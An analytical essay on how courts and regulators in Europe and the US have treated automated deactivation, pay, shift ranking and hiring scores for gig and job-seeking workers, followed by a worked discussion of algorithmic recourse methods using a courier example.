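The regulator's case began in 2020, when the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took charge because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the case had already led to two fines, one of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and one of €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. The decision on deactivations covers 2018 to 2022. It is dated 17 August 2026, and the Dutch authority published it on 21 August.

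The authority found that either suspected fraud or low customer ratings could trigger an automatic block. Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud when, for instance, a driver appeared to have taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepted trips without meaning to complete them. Uber's replies in the table are from Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

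| Trigger | What the regulator found | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Software blocked accounts temporarily, with no human involved | These blocks were usually brief, and a human reviewed the case before any permanent one |
| Low customer ratings | Software blocked accounts temporarily, and in some cases permanently, with no human involved | Uber never automated permanent deactivation |

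In fraud cases, the regulator objected to the initial temporary block, which nobody had reviewed. The Court of Appeal considered the final step, permanent deactivation, which two employees had approved. Uber could not show that they had done much more than approve it.

The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists this as a breach of Article 13 of the GDPR, which sets out what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Uber's privacy notice had mentioned automated deactivation during the period the Court of Appeal examined, so a general mention of the practice probably isn't enough.

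The regulator puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the GDPR's maximum fine of 4% would be €1.78 billion. The actual fine is a little under half of that, or 1.85% of turnover according to PPC Land (2026). The published summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the missing information.

Gilbert (2026) reports in *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority* that Uber calls the fine disproportionate and describes the practices as historic. The regulator agrees that Uber has stopped them. Uber says its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also argues that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

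The figure of 126 covers only permanent deactivations for low ratings in one year. It leaves out every driver whom the software blocked temporarily for suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a count of its own, so outsiders can't tell how many people lost income. But 126 a year is about one every three days, few enough for one employee to have examined each case carefully. If the regulator is right that nobody did, Uber can hardly blame the number of cases.

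Uber has appealed, so neither the amount of the fine nor the findings are final. It is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge. The drivers have not yet received compensation in this case. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, told Sterling that it was preparing a class action to seek compensation.

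### From a fraud flag to a blocked account

Abdalla's case shows what a reviewer needs. Two sign-ins from distant places may mean that a driver shares an account, but a stolen password or a wrong location reading would produce the same signal. A reviewer who sees only the flag cannot tell which of these happened. They would need the times, devices and locations of the sign-ins, the trips driven from the account around that time, and the driver's own explanation. They would also need the authority to lift the block.

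The platform should record all this, because Uber lost in the Court of Appeal partly for lack of examples and figures. One such figure is how often reviewers overrule the software, though a low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that the reviewers aren't paying attention.

Drivers need a specific notice as much as they need a review. A driver told only of "fraudulent application activity" can do little except deny it. If Abdalla had been given the times and places of the two sign-ins, he could have said where he was and whether he had changed his phone. A driver accused of a detour needs to know which trip it was, and might answer that the road was closed. The general factors and weights that the Court of Appeal ordered to be disclosed would not be enough for this, because Abdalla could learn from them that location counts heavily, but not that the software had his location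 wrong.

Uber's worry about helping fraudsters is more convincing when it concerns exact thresholds. If drivers knew how far apart two sign-ins must be to raise a flag, people who share accounts could stay below that threshold. A notice can give a driver the facts of their case without stating the threshold, although someone who receives several notices could start to guess it.

It is less clear whether software should ever block an account before a person has reviewed the case. The regulator treated even a temporary block as a decision with serious effects, because a blocked driver can't earn. Uber says the blocks were usually brief, but "brief" could mean anything from ten minutes to several days, and losing several days' income would be hard on a driver who rents a car by the week. But fraud costs money for as long as it continues, and a stranger driving on a stolen account could endanger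 passengers. Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions, so the fine does not make every automatic block unlawful. The Platform Work Directive is stricter and, where countries have implemented it, allows only a human to suspend an account. Software could still ask the driver for a new photo and alert an employee on duty, so that the driver could keep earning until someone reviewed the case.

Low ratings are an easier case because an average over several hundred trips falls slowly. The platform can notice the decline and have a person review it before the driver loses access.

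### Limits of the court record

None of the Dutch rulings established whether the drivers had committed fraud. The courts ruled on how Uber had reached its decisions and what it had told the drivers. Whether or not they had cheated, drivers could win because the review was symbolic or lose because Uber had held an interview. A ruling against Uber therefore does not show that the software made an error, and the rulings cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

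The findings also provide little evidence about typical cases. The two lawsuits of 2021 involved ten drivers, all backed by a workers' organisation. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* reports that the ADCU knew of more than 1,000 drivers since 2018 who said Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud and deactivated them. Uber had about 70,000 drivers in the UK at the time. Even if all those complaints were justified, calculating an error rate would also require the total number of accusations. A union probably takes strong cases to court, but Uber may also reinstate drivers quickly when its mistake is obvious, so the lawsuits could make its decisions look either worse or better than they usually were. When Hills asked how many drivers Uber had dismissed for failing its photo identity checks, and how often the technology was wrong, the company would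 not say.

All the conduct in these cases dates from 2022 or earlier. Uber may well review deactivations properly now, and the regulator accepts that automatic deactivations have ended. Checking this would require current figures on how many drivers the software flags, how many of them lose access and for how long, and how often a reviewer reverses the result. The courts ordered Uber to give explanations to individual drivers, which is a much narrower duty than publishing those figures.

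## Court and regulator findings on ranking, job assignment and pay

A platform can cut a driver's income without blocking the account, by offering fewer trips or paying less for each one. In the deactivation cases, the Amsterdam judges mainly asked whether a human had taken part in the decision. No dispatcher picks the driver for each Uber trip, so the cases about work and pay depended on the other condition in Article 22 of the GDPR, which is whether the decision affected the person seriously enough for the article to apply.

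### Drivers' requests to Ola and Uber

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in cases brought by two groups of drivers who had asked Uber and its competitor Ola for their data and an explanation of the software. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who led the drivers, had recently won a UK Supreme Court ruling that Uber must treat its drivers as workers rather than self-employed, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. Gellert and colleagues explain that the drivers wanted to use the data to prove that they were in an employment relationship. Close supervision by software would support that argument.

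The court considered the data and the explanation separately. Ola had to show drivers the personal data it used for their earnings profiles and for its fraud probability score, which predicts how reliable a driver is. It also had to disclose customers' ratings in anonymous form, WageIndicator reports. But the court rejected a request for all personal data as too general, according to Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers* (2021). From the data alone, a driver can spot a mistake in the record but can't tell how much it mattered.

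To get an explanation as well, the drivers had to show that an automated system seriously affected them. The court found that they had not shown this for Ola's earnings profile or trip assignment, or for Uber's matching of drivers and passengers. They succeeded only on Ola's automatic deductions. Ola's software took money from drivers for trips it classified as invalid, which affected their rights under the contract. Ola therefore had to tell drivers the main criteria and the role of each, so that they could check whether a deduction was correct. UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021) described the ruling as breaking new ground for workers managed by algorithms.

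Mike (2026) writes in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the court also prohibited the deductions, but Gellert and colleagues report only a duty to explain them. If the court imposed only that duty, a driver would still have to claim the money back.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that assigning trips, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores all met the test for automated decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*. In a passage that TaxiPoint quotes, the court reasoned that Uber applies its pricing system to every passenger a driver carries, and so makes "successive decisions, each with financial consequences that determine the income they can earn".

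Uber and Ola had to disclose, at an aggregate level, the factors in these decisions and their weights. The court applied the same standard to deactivation. Metikoš also quotes the judgments as requiring information complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The companies also had to hand over their internal profiles of drivers and the performance tags attached to them. WageIndicator adds that a PDF was not an acceptable format for data that drivers were entitled to receive in machine-readable form. The format matters because it is hard to add up 3,000 trips from a PDF.

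As with fraud accusations, aggregate weights may not fully explain a particular decision. Suppose Uber told a driver that distance counts most towards pay, followed by expected duration and local demand. The driver would learn that their record of refusing trips plays no part, which is probably what many drivers most want to know. But without the figures the software used for each trip, they still couldn't work out why a six-mile trip paid £11 on Tuesday and £9 on Wednesday.

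A decision about the payment company Klarna suggests a more practical standard. As Mike recounts, the Swedish data protection authority fined Klarna in 2022 because its privacy notice listed the types of data it used to assess credit applications but not the circumstances that always led to a refusal. A delivery platform could similarly tell couriers that they will always lose their priority in the next round of booking if they cancel a shift on the same day.

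### One lost trip and thousands of them

If Uber offers a trip to another driver, the first driver loses perhaps £10 and may get a different trip five minutes later. A court would have trouble calling that a serious effect. Having an employee review the decision could also easily cost more than the trip was worth.

Small losses in pay become serious when they recur. If a driver completes 2,000 trips a year and a change in the pricing software lowers pay by 50p a trip, the driver loses £1,000 a year, even though no single 50p loss would have been worth a complaint.

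A driver could not detect the cut from a single trip either, because pay varies for many reasons. Suppose pay varies around what a driver would expect from the distance and duration, with a standard deviation of £4. If the driver compares average pay for 50 trips before the change and 50 after it, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/50), or 80p, so a drop of 50p would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. With 2,000 trips on each side, the standard error falls to about 13p, and the same drop would be clear. The driver would still have to rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers.

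Mike proposes a different test, under which Article 22 applies when the software judges the driver, for instance by moving them down a ranking, because that judgment affects their access to work from then on. Mike thinks Article 22 doesn't apply when a trip goes to someone else, since the driver's standing on the platform is unchanged. Under this test, a courier whose false absences lower their reliability score has a strong case, as does a jobseeker whom an employment service puts in a low category. Austria's public employment service used software to sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work, and gave those in the lowest group less support. The Austrian data protection authority found this unlawful, but a federal court overturned the finding because legislation provided a public-interest justification.

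Mike's distinction is useful for rankings but too narrow for pay. A pricing rule that doesn't evaluate drivers can still cost a driver with a clean record £1,000 a year. Mike accepts that small automated steps can together have a serious effect, but relies on the 2021 rulings to argue that assigning trips does not. The Court of Appeal took the opposite view in 2023, and its reasoning about successive decisions seems sounder, since drivers live on what they earn over weeks and months.

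As Mike notes, claimants then have difficulty getting evidence. Drivers can record the trips they complete and the pay they see on their screens, but not the trips the software offered to someone else. To find out whether a driver is losing work, an investigator would need to know, for each request, which drivers were available, who got the offer and at what pay, and which version of the software was used.

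These records show where thousands of people were at each moment of their working day, and the GDPR forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. One compromise is for platforms to keep each driver's monthly totals of offers, waiting time and pay for several years, along with full records of a random sample of requests. The sample would be enough to test whether one group of drivers gets fewer offers than another. It would not be enough to settle a complaint about a particular evening, so the platform would also have to keep all the full records at least until the time for complaints had passed.

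A platform could also use the totals to decide when to look at a case. Mike suggests setting thresholds that trigger human review when the combined effect on a person becomes large. For example, a platform might have an employee investigate when a driver's hourly earnings fall by a fifth while those of others working the same hours in the same city do not. This would cost far less than reviewing every trip, and the driver wouldn't have to notice the problem first.

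### The collective claim over Uber's pay

A much larger case now centres on the argument about successive decisions. On 2 September 2026, less than two weeks after the Dutch regulator published its fine over deactivations, the foundation Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam. The action covers about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. WIE International's summary of the summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, defines the group as everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK.

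The foundation alleges that Uber sets pay and assigns trips through automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits. It also alleges that Uber trained its models on drivers' data without a legal basis and, from August 2021 to November 2023, sent the data to the United States without proper safeguards. It wants Uber to stop the first two practices, destroy the data it used for them and compensate the drivers.

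Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations. It told the newspaper that it calculates fares from real-time information about the trip, such as its duration and destination. It said it does not adjust the price to an individual driver's behaviour or use a history of accepted and refused trips to personalise pay. It also said that drivers see the pay and the destination before they accept, and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips.

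The drivers say that Uber has offered the same job to different people at different rates. That would not by itself disprove Uber's account, because demand can change between two offers, and one driver may be further from the passenger. An investigator would have to compare offers for the same trip at nearly the same moment, which again requires records only Uber has. In 2023 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, spoke of "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences or behaviour. He was talking about which trips drivers see, so the remark supports the allegation about assigning work better than the one about pay.

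The foundation hired the consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses. Oxera's preliminary report found that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch dataset earned less per hour on balance, and that those drivers lost an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK dataset, 66.7% of drivers lost income, and their average loss was £5,337 a year. If the other Dutch drivers' earnings had not changed, the average loss across the whole Dutch dataset would be about €3,600 a year, and it would be lower if some of them gained. The foundation obtained the trip data through access requests. Oxford researchers have also used data from such requests to study Uber's pay. Drivers who make these requests may be unhappier with their pay than other drivers.

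Even if pay is an automated decision with a serious effect, Uber could argue that it needs automation to perform its contract with drivers. That argument is convincing for matching, which has to happen within seconds, but less convincing for pay that changes from moment to moment. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports the foundation's account that Uber began moving away from fixed rates for time and distance in 2020. If so, Uber had run the same service for years with a formula that drivers could check themselves.

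Couriers in Belgium are asking for similar information. Eurofound's *Dismissed workers file lawsuit against Uber Eats* (2024) reports that sixteen former Uber Eats workers went to court in Brussels in November 2024 over their disconnection from the platform. Their requests include an account of how Uber Eats assigns deliveries.

### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

Three unions from CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued the delivery company Deliveroo over its system for booking shifts. In its ruling of 31 December 2020, the Bologna labour court examined the system's ranking rule without needing to know what any individual courier had lost.

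Every Monday, Deliveroo opened the next week's shifts to couriers in three rounds, at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00. A courier's round depended on two statistics. One measured reliability, which fell when a courier failed to show up for a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead. The other measured how often the courier worked at the busiest times of the weekend. By 17:00 the couriers in the earlier rounds had usually taken the best shifts, so couriers with poor statistics had less choice and probably less work the following week.

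The system treated all late cancellations the same, so a courier who joined a strike called at short notice had their reliability score lowered just like one who didn't feel like working. The court held that this was indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The protected ground was personal belief, which in the court's view included taking part in union action. The judge dealt mainly with strikes but also mentioned illness and caring for a sick child as legitimate reasons that the system treated like trivial ones.

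Deliveroo already disregarded absences when a courier had been injured on an earlier shift or when the platform had a technical fault, so it could not argue that software is unable to take reasons into account. The judge concluded that the company had chosen to ignore the other reasons. Deliveroo's rule would have been better for Courier D, who lost a shift because their platform counted two app failures as absences.

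The court ordered Deliveroo, which had already dropped the ranking, to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision. Deliveroo objected, correctly, that the case had not identified any courier who had actually suffered discrimination, but discrimination law requires only that a rule can put the protected group at a disadvantage. For the same reason, the judgment doesn't include how many couriers lost shifts or how many shifts they lost.

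Such a rule is harder to fix than it looks. If couriers have to give a reason for each cancellation, the platform will have a list of who was ill and who went on strike, which couriers have good reason to keep from it. The platform could instead offer a single option for a protected absence and have someone outside the company check a sample of claims. It could also ignore a fixed number of late cancellations each quarter, which would protect a courier who strikes for a day but not one who is ill for a month.

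### Foodinho's two fines

Regulators can inspect a system in ways that a claimant can't. Italy's data protection authority inspected Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, and fined it €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho argued that Article 22 didn't apply to its system because employees had set the parameters by hand. Mike explains that the authority rejected this because the software then applied those parameters to each courier without anyone reviewing the individual case. By Foodinho's argument, almost no software would count as making automated decisions, since people write the rules or choose the training data for all of it.

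The authority ordered Foodinho to let couriers reach a human and contest decisions, and to check that the data in the system were accurate and relevant. The company also had to prevent discrimination through customer feedback, which counted towards a courier's score. A customer who dislikes a courier's accent can leave a bad rating, which the software will treat the same as a complaint about cold food. The authority would have to compare ratings across many couriers to detect this, because an access request would only show that the courier's record correctly matched what the customer had entered.

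The authority made a similar finding about Deliveroo's ranking, separately from the Bologna court. Mike reports that the authority treated the ranking for peak-hour shifts as an automated decision because the way shifts were allocated over time affected couriers' earnings, even if no single shift was decisive.

In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho again, for €5 million, over its handling of more than 35,000 couriers' data. It had opened the investigation after a courier died in a road accident during a delivery and Foodinho's system sent his account a standard message saying it had been closed for breaking the terms. Foodinho still used software to score couriers and assign orders, and the authority found that couriers still had no proper way to get a person to intervene or to contest the results. It also found that the company had shared couriers' location data with other firms,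 at times even when the app was not in use.

This time the authority ordered Foodinho to rewrite its messages about blocked accounts and have trained staff assess decisions to block them. It also banned further use of facial recognition to verify couriers' identities. The authority had to repeat its finding about human intervention after three years, which suggests that an order and a fine are not enough without a later inspection. A simple test would be to file a complaint as a courier and see whether anyone with the power to change the score replies.

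### Two American lawsuits over job applications

Job applicants in the United States have no general right like Article 22, so they have turned to older laws. In January 2026 two applicants filed suit in a California court against Eightfold, whose software helps employers rank candidates. They allege that Eightfold gathers information beyond what applicants submit and scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they fit a job, and that employers may discard low-scoring applications before a person sees them. They argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets Americans see and dispute their credit files.

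Eightfold replied that its platform uses data that candidates have intentionally shared or its customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media. A court would have to decide whether this makes Eightfold a reporting agency or a supplier of tools that employers use to analyse the applications they receive.

An employer who intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give them a copy. The agency that supplied the report must investigate any information the person disputes, normally within 30 days. An applicant could then correct a wrong employment date while the job was still open, though the employer doesn't have to hold it open indefinitely. An applicant who agrees with every fact on file but thinks a score of 2 should have been a 4 would probably struggle to get it changed, because the law covers whether the information is accurate, not whether the scoring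 is sensible.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for scoring job applicants discriminates by race, age and disability. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use the software and was rejected for all of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the central claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. That preliminary ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

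Workday denies the claims. It says its customers control their hiring decisions and that its software compares applications with the qualifications an employer asks for, without using protected characteristics. Even if the software never sees an applicant's age, it can still disadvantage older applicants by preferring recent graduates, most of whom are young.

Mobley's own rejections can't establish that the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage, since a weak match with the jobs would produce the same result. Suppose 10,000 applicants over 40 and 10,000 younger ones, with similar qualifications, apply for the same kinds of job, and the software recommends 2,000 of the older applicants and 3,000 of the younger ones. The company would have to justify the gap, though no one could tell from the figures which of the 8,000 rejected older applicants should have been recommended. A group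 claim can therefore force a company to change its rule and still leave each member unsure whether they lost a job because of it.

### What each law lets a worker challenge

| Legal route | Data | Rule | Effect on a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR claims by individuals (Ola, Uber) | yes | workers can learn the main factors, but rarely get them changed | only if many workers combine their records |
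| Orders by a data protection authority (Foodinho) | yes | yes, within data protection law | yes |
| Discrimination law (Deliveroo, Workday) | not usually the issue | yes, if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason | yes |
| US consumer-report law (Eightfold, if the court agrees) | yes | no | no |

Workers for public bodies can sometimes challenge algorithms under administrative law as well. Italy's Ministry of Education used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and in 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, treated the algorithm like any other administrative act. Mike reports that the court required full disclosure of the algorithm and opportunities for human intervention and redress. A ministry has no competitors, so it can hardly claim trade secrecy as Uber and Ola did.

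Access requests and group claims work best together. The foundation suing Uber used trip records obtained through access requests to estimate lost pay, and a union could similarly use attendance logs to show that a booking rule penalises couriers who strike. The union would need logs from many couriers, so a platform that answers requests in different formats or as PDFs makes the group claim harder to bring, even if it discloses everything.

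Some bad rules break none of these laws. If courier D's app failed because it crashes on old phones, and the platform holds couriers responsible for their own equipment, D probably has no legal way to get the two absences removed, unless old phones are much more common in a protected group.

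## Advice on how to change the result when the rule stays fixed

If D can't get the two absences removed, the remaining option is to score higher next time under the same rule. Computer scientists have developed several methods for calculating what D would have to change. All of them search for the smallest or easiest change to D's record that would have gotten D a shift, but they differ in how they measure size and ease.

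Courier D scored 84, two points below the cut-off, with a reliability of 0.80 and a rating of 0.90. Reliability has a weight of 60 and the rating a weight of 40, so D would pass if reliability rose by just over 0.033 (2/60) or the rating by just over 0.05 (2/40). A combination of smaller rises in both would also work. This assumes the cut-off stays at 86, but it may rise if other couriers improve too.

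### The nearest record that would have succeeded

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, worked out how software can find a counterfactual explanation. The software looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual record, x′ is a changed version of it, f(x′) is the score the model would give the changed record, and y′ is the score the person needs. The squared term penalizes missing the needed score, and d(x, x′) penalizes moving away from the actual record. λ sets how heavily a miss counts.

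The software keeps the model fixed and adjusts x′ step by step, using the same kind of optimisation method that trains neural networks. It then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target. Suppose the platform sets D's target at 86.1, slightly above the cut-off, and measures distance as described below. The best x′ scores 85.93 with λ at 1, which is too low, and 86.08 with λ at 10, which would get D a shift. Starting the search from different points can produce different answers, so the person may get several options.

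To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then add the results. They measure variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value. Among the six couriers, it is 0.05 for reliability and 0.025 for ratings. The change in D's reliability therefore has a distance of 0.033/0.05, or 0.67, and the change in rating has a distance of 0.05/0.025, or 2. Because the reliability change has the smaller distance, the software would recommend that D miss fewer shifts.

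In a city where reliability typically varied by 0.02 and ratings by 0.05, the distances would be 1.67 for reliability and 1 for ratings. D would then receive advice from the software to get better ratings, even though D's record, the formula and the cut-off had not changed.

The choice of distance mattered as much when Wachter and colleagues tested the method on law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. When they measured distance without adjusting for scale, the method raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, far above the usual maximum of 4. With the adjusted distance, it left the earlier grades unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

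### The cheapest action, and proof that none exists

The nearest successful record may be one that the person can't reach, for instance because it would make them younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search for an action a instead:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The condition f(x + a) = +1 requires the decision to change. A(x) is the list of changes open to this person. People can't change their age or race on request, so the list excludes changes to either. Some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a degree but not lose one.

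The researchers turn this into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. D's reliability is calculated from 20 booked shifts, so it could be 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 1. Each of these values, and each possible rating, gets a yes-or-no variable and a cost fixed in advance. The solver must choose one value per feature, which can be the current one. The changes, multiplied by the weights in the formula, must add up to at least the missing points. The solver finds the combination that meets these conditions at the lowest total cost.

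It can also prove that there is no such combination. Courier F has a reliability of 0.70 and can't work any shifts before the next list comes out, so only the rating can change. Even a perfect rating would give F only 42 + 40 = 82 points, so F has no recourse for that list. A solver can do the same for many features by ruling out whole groups of combinations at once, which took less than a tenth of a second in the researchers' experiments. If a search like the one Wachter and colleagues propose finds nothing, that doesn't prove there is no solution, because the search may have missed one. But the proof works only for linear models, which add up weighted features as D's formula does. For other models, the researchers suggest a linear approximation, which might find useful advice but couldn't prove that there is none.

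A platform could run this check before it uses a model. Ustun and colleagues did so with credit data on 30,000 people. They trained several versions of a model, some using fewer features than others. All were almost equally accurate, but the ones with fewer features left some people without any recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, because nobody can undo a past default. The researchers suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults. A platform that records whether a courier has ever missed a shift without notice could make the same change, perhaps with little loss of accuracy.

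In another experiment, they trained one credit model on applicants of all ages and another without anyone under 35, and set both to approve 10% of people. They measured difficulty by percentiles, meaning a person's position relative to everyone else. To get approval, the median young adult had to move at least one feature by 14 percentiles under the first model and by 66 under the second. A delivery platform that trains its model on car drivers and then applies it to cyclists might create a similar gap.

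The advice can be absurd. For a 28-year-old applicant, the recommended changes included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. This change would indeed have raised the applicant's score, because the model gave higher scores for this kind of lateness. No lender would want to send that advice, and having to write it down might at least make the lender re-examine the model.

### When one change causes another

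Both methods treat each feature as something a person can change separately. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how this can overstate the change needed. In its example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. If the balance stays the same, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000, a rise of 33%. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a rise of about 13%, to $85,000, is enough, because it also increases the balance to $28,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

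Side effects can also make the advice fail. Suppose D can avoid absences only by working when tired, so every 0.01 gained in reliability lowers the rating by 0.01. If D raises reliability by the recommended 0.035, the score gains 2.1 points from reliability but loses 1.4 from the rating, and D ends up with 84.7. To pass 86, D would need to raise reliability by more than 0.10, about three times what the software recommended.

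Karimi and colleagues predict such effects with a causal model, a set of equations stating how each feature depends on others. The software first works out what is particular to this person, such as saving more than others on the same salary. It then makes the proposed change and recalculates every feature that depends on it. The software can then choose the action that takes the least effort, taking side effects into account. The model also separates features that nobody can change from those that people can change only indirectly. A worker can't directly choose a higher credit score, for instance, but can raise it by saving money.

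In one test, a 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The simple method advised him to wait six years. The causal method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which by the researchers' measure took 42% less effort. For 50 rejected applicants, the simple method's advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal method's with one type of model and 65% more with another.

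These reductions in effort depend on equations the researchers estimated from the data and a measure of effort they chose, and nobody tried to follow the advice. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to this problem. A delivery platform might estimate from its records how working more evenings affects ratings, but it would find it harder to learn how D's childcare affects attendance. Ignoring such links is usually worse than estimating them imperfectly, because it assumes that every side effect is zero.

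### From a number to something a person can do

"Raise your reliability by 0.035" doesn't describe an action. If the platform counts every shift D has ever booked, D has to work five more without an absence, which would bring the record to 21 out of 25 and the score to 86.4. To raise the rating above 0.95, D would need more new ratings than all those received so far, even if every new one were perfect. The two changes look fairly similar as numbers, but working the shifts could take a week, while collecting the ratings could take years.

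*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines this gap between the features a model uses and the actions a person can take. Someone who needs a higher income could change jobs, but this would reset their length of employment, which may also affect the result. If the explanation mentions only income, the person could follow it and still be rejected. Advice can also go wrong when a higher value isn't always better. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who waits too long loses the advantage.

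They also point out that the same change can be harder for some people than for others. An extra evening shift may be easy for a student and impossible for a single parent. To tailor its advice, a platform would have to ask about children, health and plans, and many workers would reasonably refuse to answer. It could instead offer several ways to change the result and let the worker choose, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. Ustun and colleagues' program can produce such a list by finding the easiest action, excluding that combination of features and searching again.

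Whoever decides how to measure the difficulty of each change also decides which changes to recommend, and a company can do this in its own interest. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that explains how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most, when the applicant wanted a lower interest rate. A delivery platform short of couriers on Saturdays could recommend Saturday work to everyone. Following that advice might raise their scores, even when some of them had an easier option.

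Researchers have rarely checked whether people can use this advice. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review which found that only 21% of studies had tested their method with users, and only 7% had compared methods with users. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, question whether the field's standard form of advice is the right one. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, built a simulation in which people fail more often at larger changes, delay reapplying and sometimes give up. This is more realistic than assuming that everyone succeeds at once, but it doesn't show whether real people can use the advice.

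### Why recourse matters, and when it becomes gaming

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) argues that recourse is valuable even to people who never need it. People make plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a better job, and the job to support a family. If a refusal at any step could be final and inexplicable, there is little point in making such plans. Knowing that they could get a refusal reversed lets people plan and trust the institutions they depend on. The paper also connects recourse to dignity, which in the Kantian tradition involves being able to set one's own goals and direct one's own life.

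Venkatasubramanian and Alfano are particularly concerned about people for whom a small setback can grow into a large one. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people whose driving licence had been suspended said they lost their jobs. Couriers who rely on next week's shifts to pay the rent are in a similar position. This is a good reason to let people recover from a bad score, and at least as strong a reason to let them appeal. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use "recourse" for any dependable way to get harmful decisions reversed, which presumably includes an appeal.

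People can sometimes raise their score without really improving. If software that analyses video interviews favours smiling, applicants can fake a smile. If a CV filter favours people called Jared, an applicant could change their name. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano exclude such tricks from recourse, because a person should get a better result by changing something relevant to the decision.

It isn't always clear which ways of raising a score count as tricks. If D stops booking shifts that might clash with childcare, D's reliability score will rise even though D works no more than before. The platform still benefits because it gets fewer last-minute absences, which is presumably why it measures reliability. Bribing customers with free drinks for five-star ratings is different, because the deliveries get no better. One test is whether the platform would still welcome the higher score if it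 knew how the courier had achieved it. Ceccon and colleagues mention recent methods that restrict advice to changes that also benefit the system giving it.

Gaming can also reveal a fault in the rule. If changing a name to Jared would get an applicant an interview, other applicants have a strong argument that the filter uses an irrelevant feature. The employer wants to keep the effect of the name secret to prevent gaming, but applicants need to know about it to contest the rule.

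### What a worker needs for a challenge

All these methods take the record on file and the rule in use as given, but a worker who contests a decision may dispute either. Advice about ratings would therefore leave D unaware of the false absences, and advice about reliability would show only that attendance mattered, not which four shifts the platform counted as missed. Ustun and colleagues note that the actions they recommend don't reflect the main reasons for a prediction. *From Explanation to Recommendation* argues that recourse should be treated as a recommendation problem rather than an explanation problem.

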